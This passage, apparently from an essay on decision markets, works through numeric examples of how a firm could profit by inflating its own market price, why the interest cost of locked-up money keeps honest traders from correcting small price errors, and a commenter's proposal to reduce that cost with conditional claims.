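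In its example, two firms compete for a government contract. A coin toss decides 1% of cases, and bets count only in those cases. In the rest, officials choose the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. A firm that bids up its own market price wins the contract through the officials' choice in 79% of cases and risks losing its bets in only 0.5%. It could therefore afford betting losses of up to 158 times what the contract is worth to it.

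Honest traders have less reason to take the other side, since they too would have money tied up in bets that almost never count. Suppose a trader in the town has to pay for her contracts a month before the decision, and could otherwise earn 4% a year in a savings account, the rate that the Manifold newsletter uses. A contract on random rejection costs about $25, so she gives up about 8 cents in interest for a bet that has only a 2% chance of counting. She gains by correcting the price only if it is wrong by more than about $4, but the extra cost that reversed the town's decision was $1.

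One commenter suggested that, instead of the full $25 in cash, the trader put up claims that pay out only if the random rejection happens. These resemble the claims in Hanson's slides and should cost about two cents per dollar promised. She would then tie up only about 50 cents, and the lost interest would no longer stop her from correcting a $1 error.
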